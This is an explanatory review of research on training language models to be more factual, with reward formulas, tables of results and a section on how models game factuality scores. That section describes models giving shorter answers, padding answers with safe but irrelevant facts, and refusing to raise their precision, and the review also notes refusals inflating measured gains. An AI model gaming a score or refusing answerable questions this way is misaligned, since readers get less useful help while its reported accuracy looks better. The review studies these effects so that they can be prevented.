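The table shows the average number of claims per answer for Llama-2-7B, as counted by FActScore. Llama-2-Chat is Meta's own version of the model, trained with RLHF.

| Model | Biographies, correct | Biographies, false | Medical, correct | Medical, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.03 | 6.41 | 9.63 | 5.50 |
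| DPO, Wikipedia scorer | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |
| DPO, consistency scorer | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |

With the Wikipedia scorer, false claims in biographies fell by 61% and correct ones rose by 40%. In medical answers, false claims fell by about half, but the number of correct ones barely changed. The consistency scorer did worse on medicine, and with the older Llama-1 it increased false claims from 6.31 to 6.88 per answer. It may be poorly suited to medical questions because many have several right answers. A model that knows five symptoms of a stroke could name a different one each time and appear to be guessing.

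Neither scorer measures how well an answer tells a story, and training also changed the style of the answers. Sentences became simpler and more direct, and some biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order. GPT-4 rated the new answers as less conversational than the SFT model's in 31 of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 21 of 32 for Llama-2.

The gain was smaller for a model that had already been through RLHF. Fine-tuning Llama-2-Chat with the Wikipedia scorer raised the accuracy of its biographies from 74.8% to 83.1%. *EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) reran the method on the same chat model with biographies of different people, and FActScore rose from 36.8% to 45.4%. The gains were similar, at 8.3 and 8.6 points, but the rerun was not fully independent because Yao worked on both papers.

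### Why more accurate examples can increase hallucination

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tested whether training Llama-2-7B on answers more accurate than its own would improve it. They gave the model a retriever, a program that finds relevant passages for it to read, and its biographies became much more accurate. They then used these biographies to train the model to work without the retriever. They used biographies of 500 people for training and 183 for testing, and measured accuracy with FActScore.

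| Training | Factual precision | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, but with the retriever | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on the model's own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieval-backed biographies | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-backed chosen and its own rejected | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

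Lin and colleagues attribute this to facts in the retrieved biographies that the model doesn't know. If a biography gives an obscure painter's birthplace and school, training on it makes those sentences more likely, but it also teaches the model to state a birthplace and school for other people. When the model writes about someone new without passages to read, it guesses these details. Training on the model's own answers avoids this because the model could already produce the details in them. DPO probably did more damage than SFT because unfamiliar detail was the most consistent difference between the chosen and rejected answers.

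The result does not hold everywhere. When Kang and colleagues used retrieval-backed biographies as the chosen answers, FActScore rose from 36.8% to 50.2%, a larger gain than with the model's own answers. It reached 53.9% when a program also corrected each sentence as the model wrote it. Kang and colleagues started from the chat model, whereas Lin and colleagues started from the pretrained one, and the two groups used different versions of FActScore. One possible explanation is that the chat model already wrote in confident detail, so training on the pairs added less of that habit.

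Later research on SFT supports the idea that training on unfamiliar facts can do harm, but also suggests that the harm can be avoided. In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), models trained on a larger share of unknown claims were worse at refusing questions they should have refused, and a smaller share of their refusals were justified. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that a model can learn new facts without hallucinating more if training limits how far its output probabilities drift. The harm may therefore come less from the new facts than from other changes that occur as the model learns them.

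### Factual training for a general assistant

Biographies are a convenient test because accuracy is nearly all that matters in them, but a general assistant also has to write stories and follow instructions. Lin and colleagues therefore had the model classify whether each instruction needed a factual answer, as a request for a brief history of coffee does. For factual instructions, SFT used the pretrained model's own answers in place of human-written ones. DPO then combined ordinary preference pairs, labelled by the SFT model for general quality, with factual pairs labelled by a retrieval-based fact-checker. Each factual pair consisted of the most and least accurate of several answers. Using every pair of answers that clearly differed in accuracy worked no better.

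With Llama-2-70B, ordinary DPO after SFT raised the number of false claims per biography from 26.8 to 35.0. With the factual versions of SFT and DPO, the model made 28.5 false claims per biography and slightly more correct ones than after ordinary training. Its factual precision was 47.9%, compared with 42.3%. A GPT-4 judge preferred its answers to the ordinary model's 51.2% of the time, so the gain in accuracy didn't appear to make it less helpful. However, the pretrained model had reached 53.1% precision on biographies when given a few examples to follow, so the method reduced but didn't eliminate the accuracy lost in turning a pretrained model into an assistant.

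Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt the 70B models with substitutes for the unreleased reward models and the retired GPT-4 judge. They reproduced the gain in accuracy, with a biography score of 54.2%, but their results did not support the claim about helpfulness, because the substitute judge preferred the factual model's answers only 37.7% of the time.

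### Repairing preferences that favour false answers

Another approach is to correct the pairs in an existing preference dataset where the judge preferred a false answer to a true one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called F-DPO. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer in a public dataset as factual or hallucinated. A program then swapped the chosen and rejected answers wherever the chosen one was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual. A language model also inserted two or three errors into correct answers to create more pairs with a clear difference. Of the final 45,000 pairs, 20,000 had one factual and one hallucinated answer, 15,000 had two factual answers and 10,000 had two hallucinated ones.

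F-DPO also changes the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(m - \beta\lambda\,\Delta h\big)$$

Here $m$ is the usual DPO margin, and $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 if both answers have the same label. The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 100, so a factual pair counts as unlearned until the gap between its two log-probabilities has widened by 100. With $\beta$ at 0.1, ordinary DPO's weight on a pair falls from 0.5 to 0.12 as the gap widens by 20. Over the same range, F-DPO's weight on a factual pair starts at almost 1 and stays above 0.999. The extra term thus doubles the initial weight on factual pairs and keeps it from falling as quickly, which could also make likelihood displacement worse.

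For Qwen3-8B, the change to the loss mattered more than the swaps:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 42.4% |
| DPO | 30.2% |
| DPO with swapped labels | 28.0% |
| DPO with the extra margin | 15.0% |
| F-DPO (both) | 8.4% |

The hallucination rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. Ordinary DPO raised the rate in five of seven models, while F-DPO lowered it relative to the starting model in six. The exception was Gemma-2-2B, whose rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6%.

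GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, on test prompts from the same dataset. Chaduvula and colleagues compared a sample of its scores with human ones and found a correlation of 0.8, which is good but leaves room for mistakes shared by the labels and the grades. Their printed examples include one such mistake. When asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, the DPO model complied and the F-DPO model refused. GPT-4o-mini scored the compliant answer 1 out of 10 for factuality, partly because it promoted illegal acts, and scored the refusal 9. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from more frequent refusals.

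Other tests gave more modest results. On AlpacaEval's general instructions, again judged by GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. The best evidence for F-DPO comes from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions and has an answer key. Qwen2.5-14B picked the true option 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

### Scoring whether an explanation supports its answer

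Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *RLearner-LLM*, trained models to explain the answers to multiple-choice questions in biology, law and medicine. They scored each explanation in two ways. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, gave the probability $S$ that the explanation implies the correct option. A language model rated the explanation's quality, $V$, from 1 to 5. The simpler of their two formulas averages the scores after putting them on the same scale:

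$$H = 0.5\,S + 0.5\,\frac{V-1}{4}$$

An explanation with $S = 0.9$ and $V = 3$ scores 0.70, so it ranks above a more polished one with $S = 0.1$ and $V = 4$, which scores 0.425. The other formula multiplies the scores, penalises length and rejects explanations that cover too little of the correct option. DPO used 143 to 632 pairs, depending on the model. The table gives the average entailment score after SFT and after DPO.

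| Course | LLaMA-2-13B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff biology | 0.06 to 0.32 | 0.20 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.35 |
| Sydney biology | 0.05 to 0.36 | 0.17 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.23 |
| Auckland law | 0.27 to 0.32 | 0.32 to 0.23 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| UK medicine, year 1 | 0.09 to 0.43 | 0.25 to 0.21 | 0.30 to 0.39 |
| UK medicine, year 2 | 0.23 to 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.39 |

The score rose in 11 of the 15 cases. It fell for Qwen3 on Cardiff biology, Auckland law and first-year medicine, and for Gemma 4 on Sydney biology. Bao and colleagues suggest that models with high scores after SFT had less room to improve, which could explain a flat result but not Qwen3's drop of more than a quarter on law. Qwen3's explanations still covered more of the correct option in all five courses, whereas Gemma 4's covered less in four.

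Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the same entailment model labelled the pairs and graded the results. When LLaMA-2 trained on the quality ratings alone, its entailment score on Cardiff biology still rose from 0.06 to 0.30, so at least that rise didn't depend on training with the entailment model. Combining the two scores therefore added little there. The trained model took less than a third as long to write each explanation, which suggests the explanations were shorter, and shorter text alone may make it easier for the entailment model to find the answer. A high score is also weak evidence of good reasoning, because an explanation that only states the correct option also implies that option.

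When GPT-4o-mini compared whole explanations, it rated the trained Qwen3 model's above the SFT version's in 95 of 100 cases. It also rated its own explanations above the trained model's in 95 of 100. Bao and colleagues attribute the second result to a bias towards longer answers. They may be right, but GPT-4o-mini may simply have written better explanations, and it is hard to trust its judgments in the first comparison but not the second.

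### Combining imperfect metrics

Evidence for combining metrics is more convincing when researchers evaluate the result with different ones. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson did this for one-sentence summaries of news articles and Reddit posts in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*. The model generated two similar summaries of each text. One metric compared their meaning with the source's, and another tested whether the source implied them. The researchers discarded pairs that the metrics ranked differently, which removed 27% to 37% of the data. They evaluated the trained models mainly with AlignScore, which they had not used for labelling.

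On news articles, AlignScore rose from 61.9 to 86.6 for BART, a small model from 2019. Newer models gained much less. LLaMA-3.2-3B rose from 86.1 to 88.7, and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 82.5 to 83.2. Requiring the two metrics to agree helped both newer models, but slightly lowered GPT-J's score on Reddit posts compared with using both metrics unfiltered. Requiring agreement also can't remove an error that both metrics make.

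Pairing similar summaries did no apparent harm, despite the risk of displacement. BART scored 86.6 when the summaries in each pair were nearly identical, but only 72.0 when one of them came from random sampling, which made the errors too easy to spot.

Ye and colleagues used no human graders. ChatGPT judged the starting model's summaries better overall in seven of eight comparisons, mostly because they contained more detail.

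### Do people find fewer errors too?

If a scorer labels the training pairs and grades the trained model, the model may have learned to satisfy the scorer without becoming more accurate. Only a few of these experiments include a human check. Tian and colleagues hired people online to count the facts and errors in Llama-1's answers, using the relevant Wikipedia article:

| Task | Judge | After SFT | After factual DPO |
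|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | People | 58.2% | 84.6% |
| Biographies | FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% |
| Medical | People | 66.2% | 83.8% |
| Medical | FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% |

FActScore rated biographies about 8 points too high both before and after training, so its estimate of the gain was almost right. For medical answers, the harder subject, it measured a gain of 27 points, while human raters measured 18. The improvement was therefore real, but FActScore overstated the medical gain by about half. The human raters and FActScore relied on the same Wikipedia articles, so this check would miss any errors in those articles.

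A stronger check comes from a medical study whose final judges had no part in labelling the preference pairs. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, had Llama-3.1-8B write discharge instructions from hospital notes. A program flagged medical terms that the notes did not support, and the model revised its text. The revised version became the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. Clinicians who did not know which model had written each text then counted 29 hallucinations before training and 15 after DPO. SFT on instructions written by clinicians raised the count to 57, possibly because the clinicians had drawn on knowledge that was not in the notes. These counts are small, and 15 is the result for the best of the trained versions.

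Amatya and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against a general benefit. They retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five factuality methods, including the one from Lin and colleagues, and gave all the models the same tests. They checked long answers against web search results and used GPT-4o to grade short ones. Apart from two results on long answers, no method did significantly better than the original model. Changing the evidence source or the judge affected the scores more than any method did.

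That comparison did not include F-DPO or Tian and colleagues' original method, and it trained small add-on adapters instead of the whole model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already had extensive preference training, which probably left less room for improvement. Even so, large gains on Llama-1 and Llama-2 are poor evidence that a recent model would benefit as much.

### Learning facts or learning what to leave out

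A model can raise its factual precision without getting any more facts right. If a biography has 12 correct claims and 5 false ones, deleting 3 of the false ones raises its precision from 71% to 86%.

In Tian and colleagues' results, the number of correct claims in Llama-2's biographies rose from 12 to 17, which can't be explained by the model leaving out false claims. None of the people in the test appeared in the preference pairs, so the model must have learned these facts in pretraining, and DPO made it more likely to state them. But with the consistency scorer, false claims fell by three per biography and correct ones also fell slightly, which looks much more like learning what to leave out.

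Other experiments suggest that models make fewer errors mostly by leaving things out. In an example from Lin and colleagues, all the models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies of Ji Sung, a well-known actor. For Marianne McAndrew, a more obscure actor, the model trained with ordinary DPO wrote a long biography full of errors, while the one trained for factuality wrote a shorter biography with fewer errors. In *InFact* (2025), which used questions with short answers, most of the improvement came from giving fewer wrong answers and declining to answer when appropriate, without a major drop in the share of questions answered correctly.

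Users often need a model to leave things out, particularly in medicine, and the clinicians rated the discharge instructions as more relevant after DPO than before. But omission corrects only some errors, because a model can avoid an unsupported addition by saying less, whereas it has to get the fact right to correct a contradiction. In Seethakantha and colleagues' experiment, unsupported additions fell from 21 to 7, while statements that contradicted the patient's notes stayed at 8.

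## How do models game a factuality score, and what prevents it?

Reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer, are much better at mathematics and programming than earlier models, but several studies have found that they also make more false claims. Developers could use reinforcement learning to make them more accurate too, if they have an automatic score for factuality. However, a model can raise its score in ways that make its answers worse for the reader.

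### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, compared two reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, using six sets of questions that call for long answers. They scored the answers with VeriScore, which splits each answer into claims and checks each claim against Google search results. DeepSeek-R1 had an average factual precision of 44.7%, about 10 points below DeepSeek-V3. QwQ-32B scored 38.3%, about 13 points below Qwen 2.5 32B. QwQ made more correct claims per answer than Qwen (27.3 against 21.9), but R1 made fewer than V3.

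When asked which answers followed the instructions better, GPT-4o still chose R1's 55% and QwQ's 68% of the time. Preference pairs labelled by GPT-4o would have favoured the less accurate model.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports the same pattern on three other benchmarks, both for models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and for smaller ones trained to imitate R1's reasoning traces. In 200 sampled cases that the researchers examined by hand, most errors came from incorrect reasoning steps.

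Researchers disagree about whether the pattern is general. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) links the extra hallucinations to incomplete training, meaning either training only on another model's traces or reinforcement learning without SFT first. However, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, point to evidence that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after SFT. R1 went through both stages and still did worse than V3 in Chen and colleagues' tests, so incomplete training can't be the whole explanation.

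Longer reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause either. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on questions beyond their knowledge, reasoning models hallucinated more than other models, but a larger reasoning budget did not raise the rate. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one, although it often hit the token limit at medium and high.

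All these comparisons between reasoning models and their counterparts are hard to interpret because the models usually differ in more than their reasoning training. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, reviewed 58 sources and found no comparison under matched conditions in which a specific change both improved a model's reasoning and made it less factually reliable.

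Newer reasoning models have also become more accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, particularly at very low reasoning settings. OpenAI had found only a slight improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Both tests use ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error by an earlier model. They may overstate the gains of new models because the conversations were chosen for earlier models' mistakes.

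### Three ways to raise precision without helping the reader

The simplest way for a model to game a factuality score is to say less. An answer with one fact and an answer with fifty both have a factual precision of 100% if every fact is correct, but the shorter answer is much easier to get right. Short answers have an even greater advantage when a score gives credit only to answers with no errors. If each claim has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, a ten-claim answer is free of errors 82% of the time and a forty-claim answer only 45% of the time.

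A model can also keep its answer long but switch to facts that are easy to get right. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail, but it left out that he defended John Lennon against deportation, which a useful answer would have mentioned. In the extreme case, a model could answer every question by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article.

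The remaining way to game the score is to refuse to answer. Some scoring rules reward this by giving a perfect score to an answer with no claims, while others give it zero.

### Matching the lengths of preference pairs

Accurate answers tend to be shorter because they lack false claims. If a developer always chooses the more accurate of two answers, the chosen one will usually be shorter, and a model trained on these choices with DPO can learn to write short answers instead of accurate ones.

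Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this when they built their pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote ten answers to each of about 4,000 questions, and VeriScore measured the precision of each answer. From each set of ten, they took the pair with the largest difference in precision, subject to two conditions. The difference had to exceed 10 percentage points, so that the label reflected a real difference in quality, and the chosen answer's length had to be within 10% of the rejected one's. They dropped questions with no such pair and kept about 3,700 pairs.

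Before DPO, Chen and colleagues had trained the model with SFT on the most precise of ten answers to each of another 3,000 questions, without controlling for length. This reduced supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. DPO on the length-matched pairs then raised them to 25.7. They did not report a run on unmatched pairs, so it is uncertain how much the matching contributed, but the model clearly didn't learn to write less during DPO.

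### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

For online training, Chen and colleagues replaced the pairs with a reward for each answer:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. $B$ is 1 if the original Llama model judges the answer better than a reference answer it wrote itself, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

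The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator. Chen and colleagues added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but it also penalises very short answers. An answer with one claim scores 0.5 if that claim is correct, while an answer with nine claims scores 0.9 if all are correct.

The second term rewards detail. The logarithm makes each extra claim worth less than the one before, so a model can't make up for poor precision just by piling up claims. Suppose one answer has 9 claims, all supported, and another has 50 claims, of which 40 are supported, and the judge's verdict is the same for both:

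| | 9 of 9 supported | 40 of 50 supported |
|---|---|---|
| Precision term | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| log(1 + F) | 2.30 | 3.71 |
| Total with λ = 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Total with λ = 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.16 |

The longer answer scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.08. Whether it should score higher depends on how the reader weighs 31 more correct facts against ten false ones.

The precision term also explains why models drift toward safe facts. Adding a claim raises the expected value of $F/(T+1)$ only if the claim's chance of being true is higher than the current value of $F/(T+1)$. After nine correct claims, the next one must therefore be more than 90% likely to be true. A birth date for Leon Wildes may be only 70% likely to be right, so including it would lower the expected score, while a textbook fact about visas would raise it. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 lowers the threshold to about 81%, but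 a safe fact still raises the score more than a risky one.

The third term is meant to stop the drift. A judge that compares the answer with an ordinary reply to the same question should detect when the answer goes off topic. The judge doesn't need to be good at checking facts, because VeriScore does that.

The original VeriScore is also too slow for training that has to score thousands of new answers, because it takes about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by checking claims in parallel on 32 GPUs.

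### What the three-part reward achieved

The table gives averages over the six test sets. VeriScore measured the claims, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Factual precision | Supported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
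| SFT, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

GRPO cut the share of unsupported claims by 23.1 percentage points and raised the number of supported claims by 23%. DPO did almost as well on precision, but GPT-4o rated the original model's answers above the DPO model's more than 60% of the time.

It would be easy to credit online training for the difference, but the two methods also had different goals. The DPO pairs reflected precision alone, while the GRPO reward also included the judge's verdict. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with several versions of the reward, which helps to separate the two effects:

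| λ (detail) | μ (judge's verdict) | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When Chen and colleagues trained with GRPO and rewarded only precision, the win rate was 43.5%, about 6 points above DPO's. Adding the judge's verdict to the reward raised the win rate by another 11 points, so roughly two-thirds of GRPO's advantage over DPO came from what they rewarded rather than when they sampled the answers.

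The run with the highest precision had the worst win rate. It also had many more supported claims than the original model, so a developer who tracked only precision and detail would have picked it as the best. Chen and colleagues found that its answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

The main result comes from the run with $\lambda = 0$, so the 23% rise in detail happened without any reward for detail. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.1 produced far more supported claims, but the win rate fell below 50% again. The judge's verdict was the main safeguard against gaming, and the reward for detail controlled answer length.

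Even in the main run, the trained model may still drift toward less relevant facts. On Factory-Hard, a set of difficult questions, the original model made only 7.8 supported claims per answer, while the trained model made 20.2. It seems unlikely that an 8-billion-parameter model could find that many more relevant facts, and GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers only 47.1% of the time there.

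No people checked the answers. Chen and colleagues used different language models to check facts in training and in evaluation, which reduces the risk that the trained model learned one checker's quirks, but both checkers followed the same VeriScore procedure. Human checks would be particularly useful because Amatya and colleagues had found that five factuality methods made little difference to the same Llama model.

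### When does it pay to decline?

If a reward gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, guessing can only raise the score, so training never favors "I don't know" over a guess. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes research in which reasoning models failed to refuse unanswerable questions more often than other models did. Song, Shi and Zhao named this side effect of reinforcement learning the "hallucination tax".

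Reporting errors separately from correct answers reveals guessing that accuracy alone would hide. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the August version of GPT-5 answered 46% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, correctly and hallucinated on 49%, which leaves about 5% that it declined to answer. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining about nine times out of ten.

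A separate reward for refusals can make declining to answer worthwhile. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal $r$, guessing has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the chance of being right is above $r$. If a wrong answer instead earns −1 and a refusal 0, the threshold is 50%. The reward values should depend on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

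Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, set $r$ at 0.1 for questions with short answers. This looks like a weak incentive, since a model should still guess when it has an 11% chance of being right. They trained two small reasoning models with a variant of GRPO on trivia and mathematics questions, and made a quarter of the mathematics questions unanswerable. An answer key supplied the labels. The results for Qwen3-4B were as follows:

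| Test | | Correct | Wrong | Declined or no usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Before | 33.7% | 65.9% | 0.4% |
| | After | 45.4% | 28.9% | 25.7% |
| SimpleQA | Before | 2.7% | 70.6% | 26.7% |
| | After | 1.8% | 13.0% | 85.2% |

On TriviaQA, the model gave fewer wrong answers and more correct ones. On SimpleQA, wrong answers fell by more than four-fifths, but correct answers also fell by a third. The model initially answered so few of these questions correctly that refusing nearly all of them was the best policy under this reward.

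The standard form of GRPO may amplify the small reward for refusing, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. On a question that the model never gets right, one refusal among seven wrong answers gets the same advantage from its reward of 0.1 as a correct answer in its place would get from a reward of 1.

Models also learned to refuse faster than they learned to answer correctly. When the other model, MiMo-7B, trained on TriviaQA, its rate of wrong answers dropped sharply in the first 40 steps while accuracy barely moved. Accuracy rose only after the error rate had levelled off.

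The trained models refused far more unanswerable questions. On unanswerable mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 5.5% to 74.2%. A model could score 100% on that test by refusing everything, but Qwen3-4B still solved about as many problems from the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, as it had before training.

However, the model's refusals depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to answer "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When Wang and colleagues left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model refused none of the unanswerable questions. They recommend that developers include the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before the user's message.

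### What caution does to long answers

For long answers, Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 only if the language model GPT-OSS-120B found every claim supported. They subtracted up to 0.2 for thin answers and another 0.2 for formatting faults such as garbled text. The table shows the average number of claims per answer for Qwen3-4B, calculated from their totals and accuracy rates. The model answers from a supplied document in FACTS Grounding and from memory in the other two tests.

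| Test | Supported, before and after | Unsupported, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | 7.1 to 3.9 | 1.4 to 0.3 |
| LongFact | 20.3 to 14.3 | 2.3 to 0.4 |
| FActScore biographies | 4.8 to 6.1 | 11.8 to 1.9 |

On biographies, where the model had been wrong most of the time, training removed ten false claims per answer and added one correct claim. On the other two tests, FACTS Grounding and LongFact, it removed about three correct claims for every false one. That is a poor trade for most readers, although the share of answers with no errors rose from 47% to 79% on FACTS Grounding and from 38% to 73% on LongFact.

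Refusals inflated the result for biographies. The share of error-free answers rose from 5% to 44%, but an answer with no claims counted as error-free, and a human check found that the model refused about 30% of the questions. Therefore, only around 14% of its answers were biographies without errors.

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep the answers detailed. One gave a reward when a language model judged the new answer more informative than the original model's. This failed to increase the number of claims, possibly because the judge counted false claims against the original answers. The other rewarded the number of claims directly. The answers became longer but were less accurate on all three tests than with any other version of the reward.

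### Rubrics for what an answer should contain

A reward for the number of claims gives every true claim equal credit. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), much of the same team, tried to specify which facts each answer needed. In *From Refuse to Richness*, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a checklist, or rubric, of required and optional points for every question, and a third model merged the two. The coverage score $C$ runs from 0 to 1. Required points earn up to 0.8, and optional points earn up to 0.2 more, but only if the answer covers all the required ones. With five required and four optional points, an answer that covers four required points and all the optional ones scores 0.64. One that covers all five required points and two optional ones scores 0.9.

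They compared five rewards, again with GRPO. In the formulas below, $G$ is 1 if a language model finds no unsupported sentence in the answer and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the number of supported sentences, and $B$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. "Supported" in the table is the percentage of answers with no unsupported sentence, and coverage is the average of $C$ as a percentage. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B graded the answers.

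| Reward | Qwen3-4B: supported | Coverage | Claims | R1-Distill-Llama-8B: supported | Coverage | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4 | 45.9 | 16.0 | 20.6 | 36.4 | 19.4 |
| $G$ | 41.2 | 33.4 | 11.7 | 51.2 | 16.3 | 8.6 |
| $G + 0.1\log(1+F) + 0.1B$ | 30.8 | 41.8 | 19.9 | 49.6 | 22.3 | 8.9 |
| $C$ | 9.7 | 54.6 | 36.0 | 14.9 | 52.8 | 34.5 |
| $0.5G + 0.5C$ | 25.8 | 48.0 | 23.0 | 49.9 | 45.7 | 17.3 |
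| $0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1B$ | 27.3 | 49.9 | 24.9 | 38.2 | 46.1 | 17.8 |

Rewarding support alone roughly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less of what the questions asked. In early runs with the Llama model, answers shrank so fast that Wang and colleagues had to add a penalty for very short ones. Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect. The models made about twice as many claims as before, and fewer of their answers were fully supported.

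The combined rewards improved both support and coverage for both models. Wang and colleagues prefer the version with the judge's verdict because it did better on other tasks, including creative writing. But for the Llama model, the simpler combination produced more fully supported answers (49.9% against 38.2%) with almost the same coverage. Qwen's gains were modest with either version, and about three-quarters of its answers still contained an unsupported sentence.

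The reward in the third row is adapted from Chen and colleagues' formula. Qwen trained with it made more claims than the untrained model but had lower coverage, which is consistent with the extra claims being irrelevant. This isn't a fair test of the original formula, because the adaptation replaces the precision term with the all-or-nothing $G$ and sets $\lambda$ to 0.1, the value at which Chen and colleagues saw gaming reappear.

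Under the all-or-nothing support term, an answer loses the full 0.5 for its first unsupported sentence and nothing more for later ones, and the rubric doesn't fix this weakness. When the model is bound to make some mistake, the best policy under the combined reward is to cover every point on the rubric and guess the details. This may have contributed to Qwen's results on biographies written from memory. After training with any of the five rewards, less than 1% of these biographies were fully supported, compared with about 10% before.

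Rubrics also favour long answers, which are more likely to cover each point. OpenAI corrects for this when it reports results on HealthBench Professional, a rubric-based test of medical answers for clinicians. It deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowered GPT-6 Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. A training reward could include a similar deduction, but a fixed rate would also penalise answers that need to be long.

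## Can training target the step where reasoning goes wrong?

Training on preference labels for whole solutions penalizes every step of the rejected answer, including the sound steps before the mistake. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) points out that most wrong solutions to mathematics problems start well and go wrong partway through. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (Xiong, Payani and Fekri, 2026) reports that the position of the first error varied widely across 100 long reasoning traces with wrong answers.

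Here is an invented example. A bakery makes 5 trays of 12 rolls, burns 10 rolls, gives away a fifth of the rest and sells the others for £2 each. How much money does it take? The right answer is £80, but a model writes this:

| Step | Working | Chance of reaching £80 from here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 12 = 60 rolls | 65% |
| 2 | 60 − 10 = 50 unburnt rolls | 80% |
| 3 | A fifth of 50 is 15 | 10% |
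| 4 | 50 − 15 = 35 rolls to sell | 2% |
| 5 | 35 × £2 = £70 | 0% |

The last column is the share of fresh attempts continued from each step that would end at £80. The share is 60% before step 1. It stays above zero after step 3 because the model sometimes corrects its mistake.

Only step 3 contains an error, since steps 4 and 5 follow logically from its wrong number. But if this solution is the rejected answer in a preference pair, DPO trains the model against all five steps, except for any opening words the solution shares with the chosen answer.

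### Rewarding steps or rewarding answers

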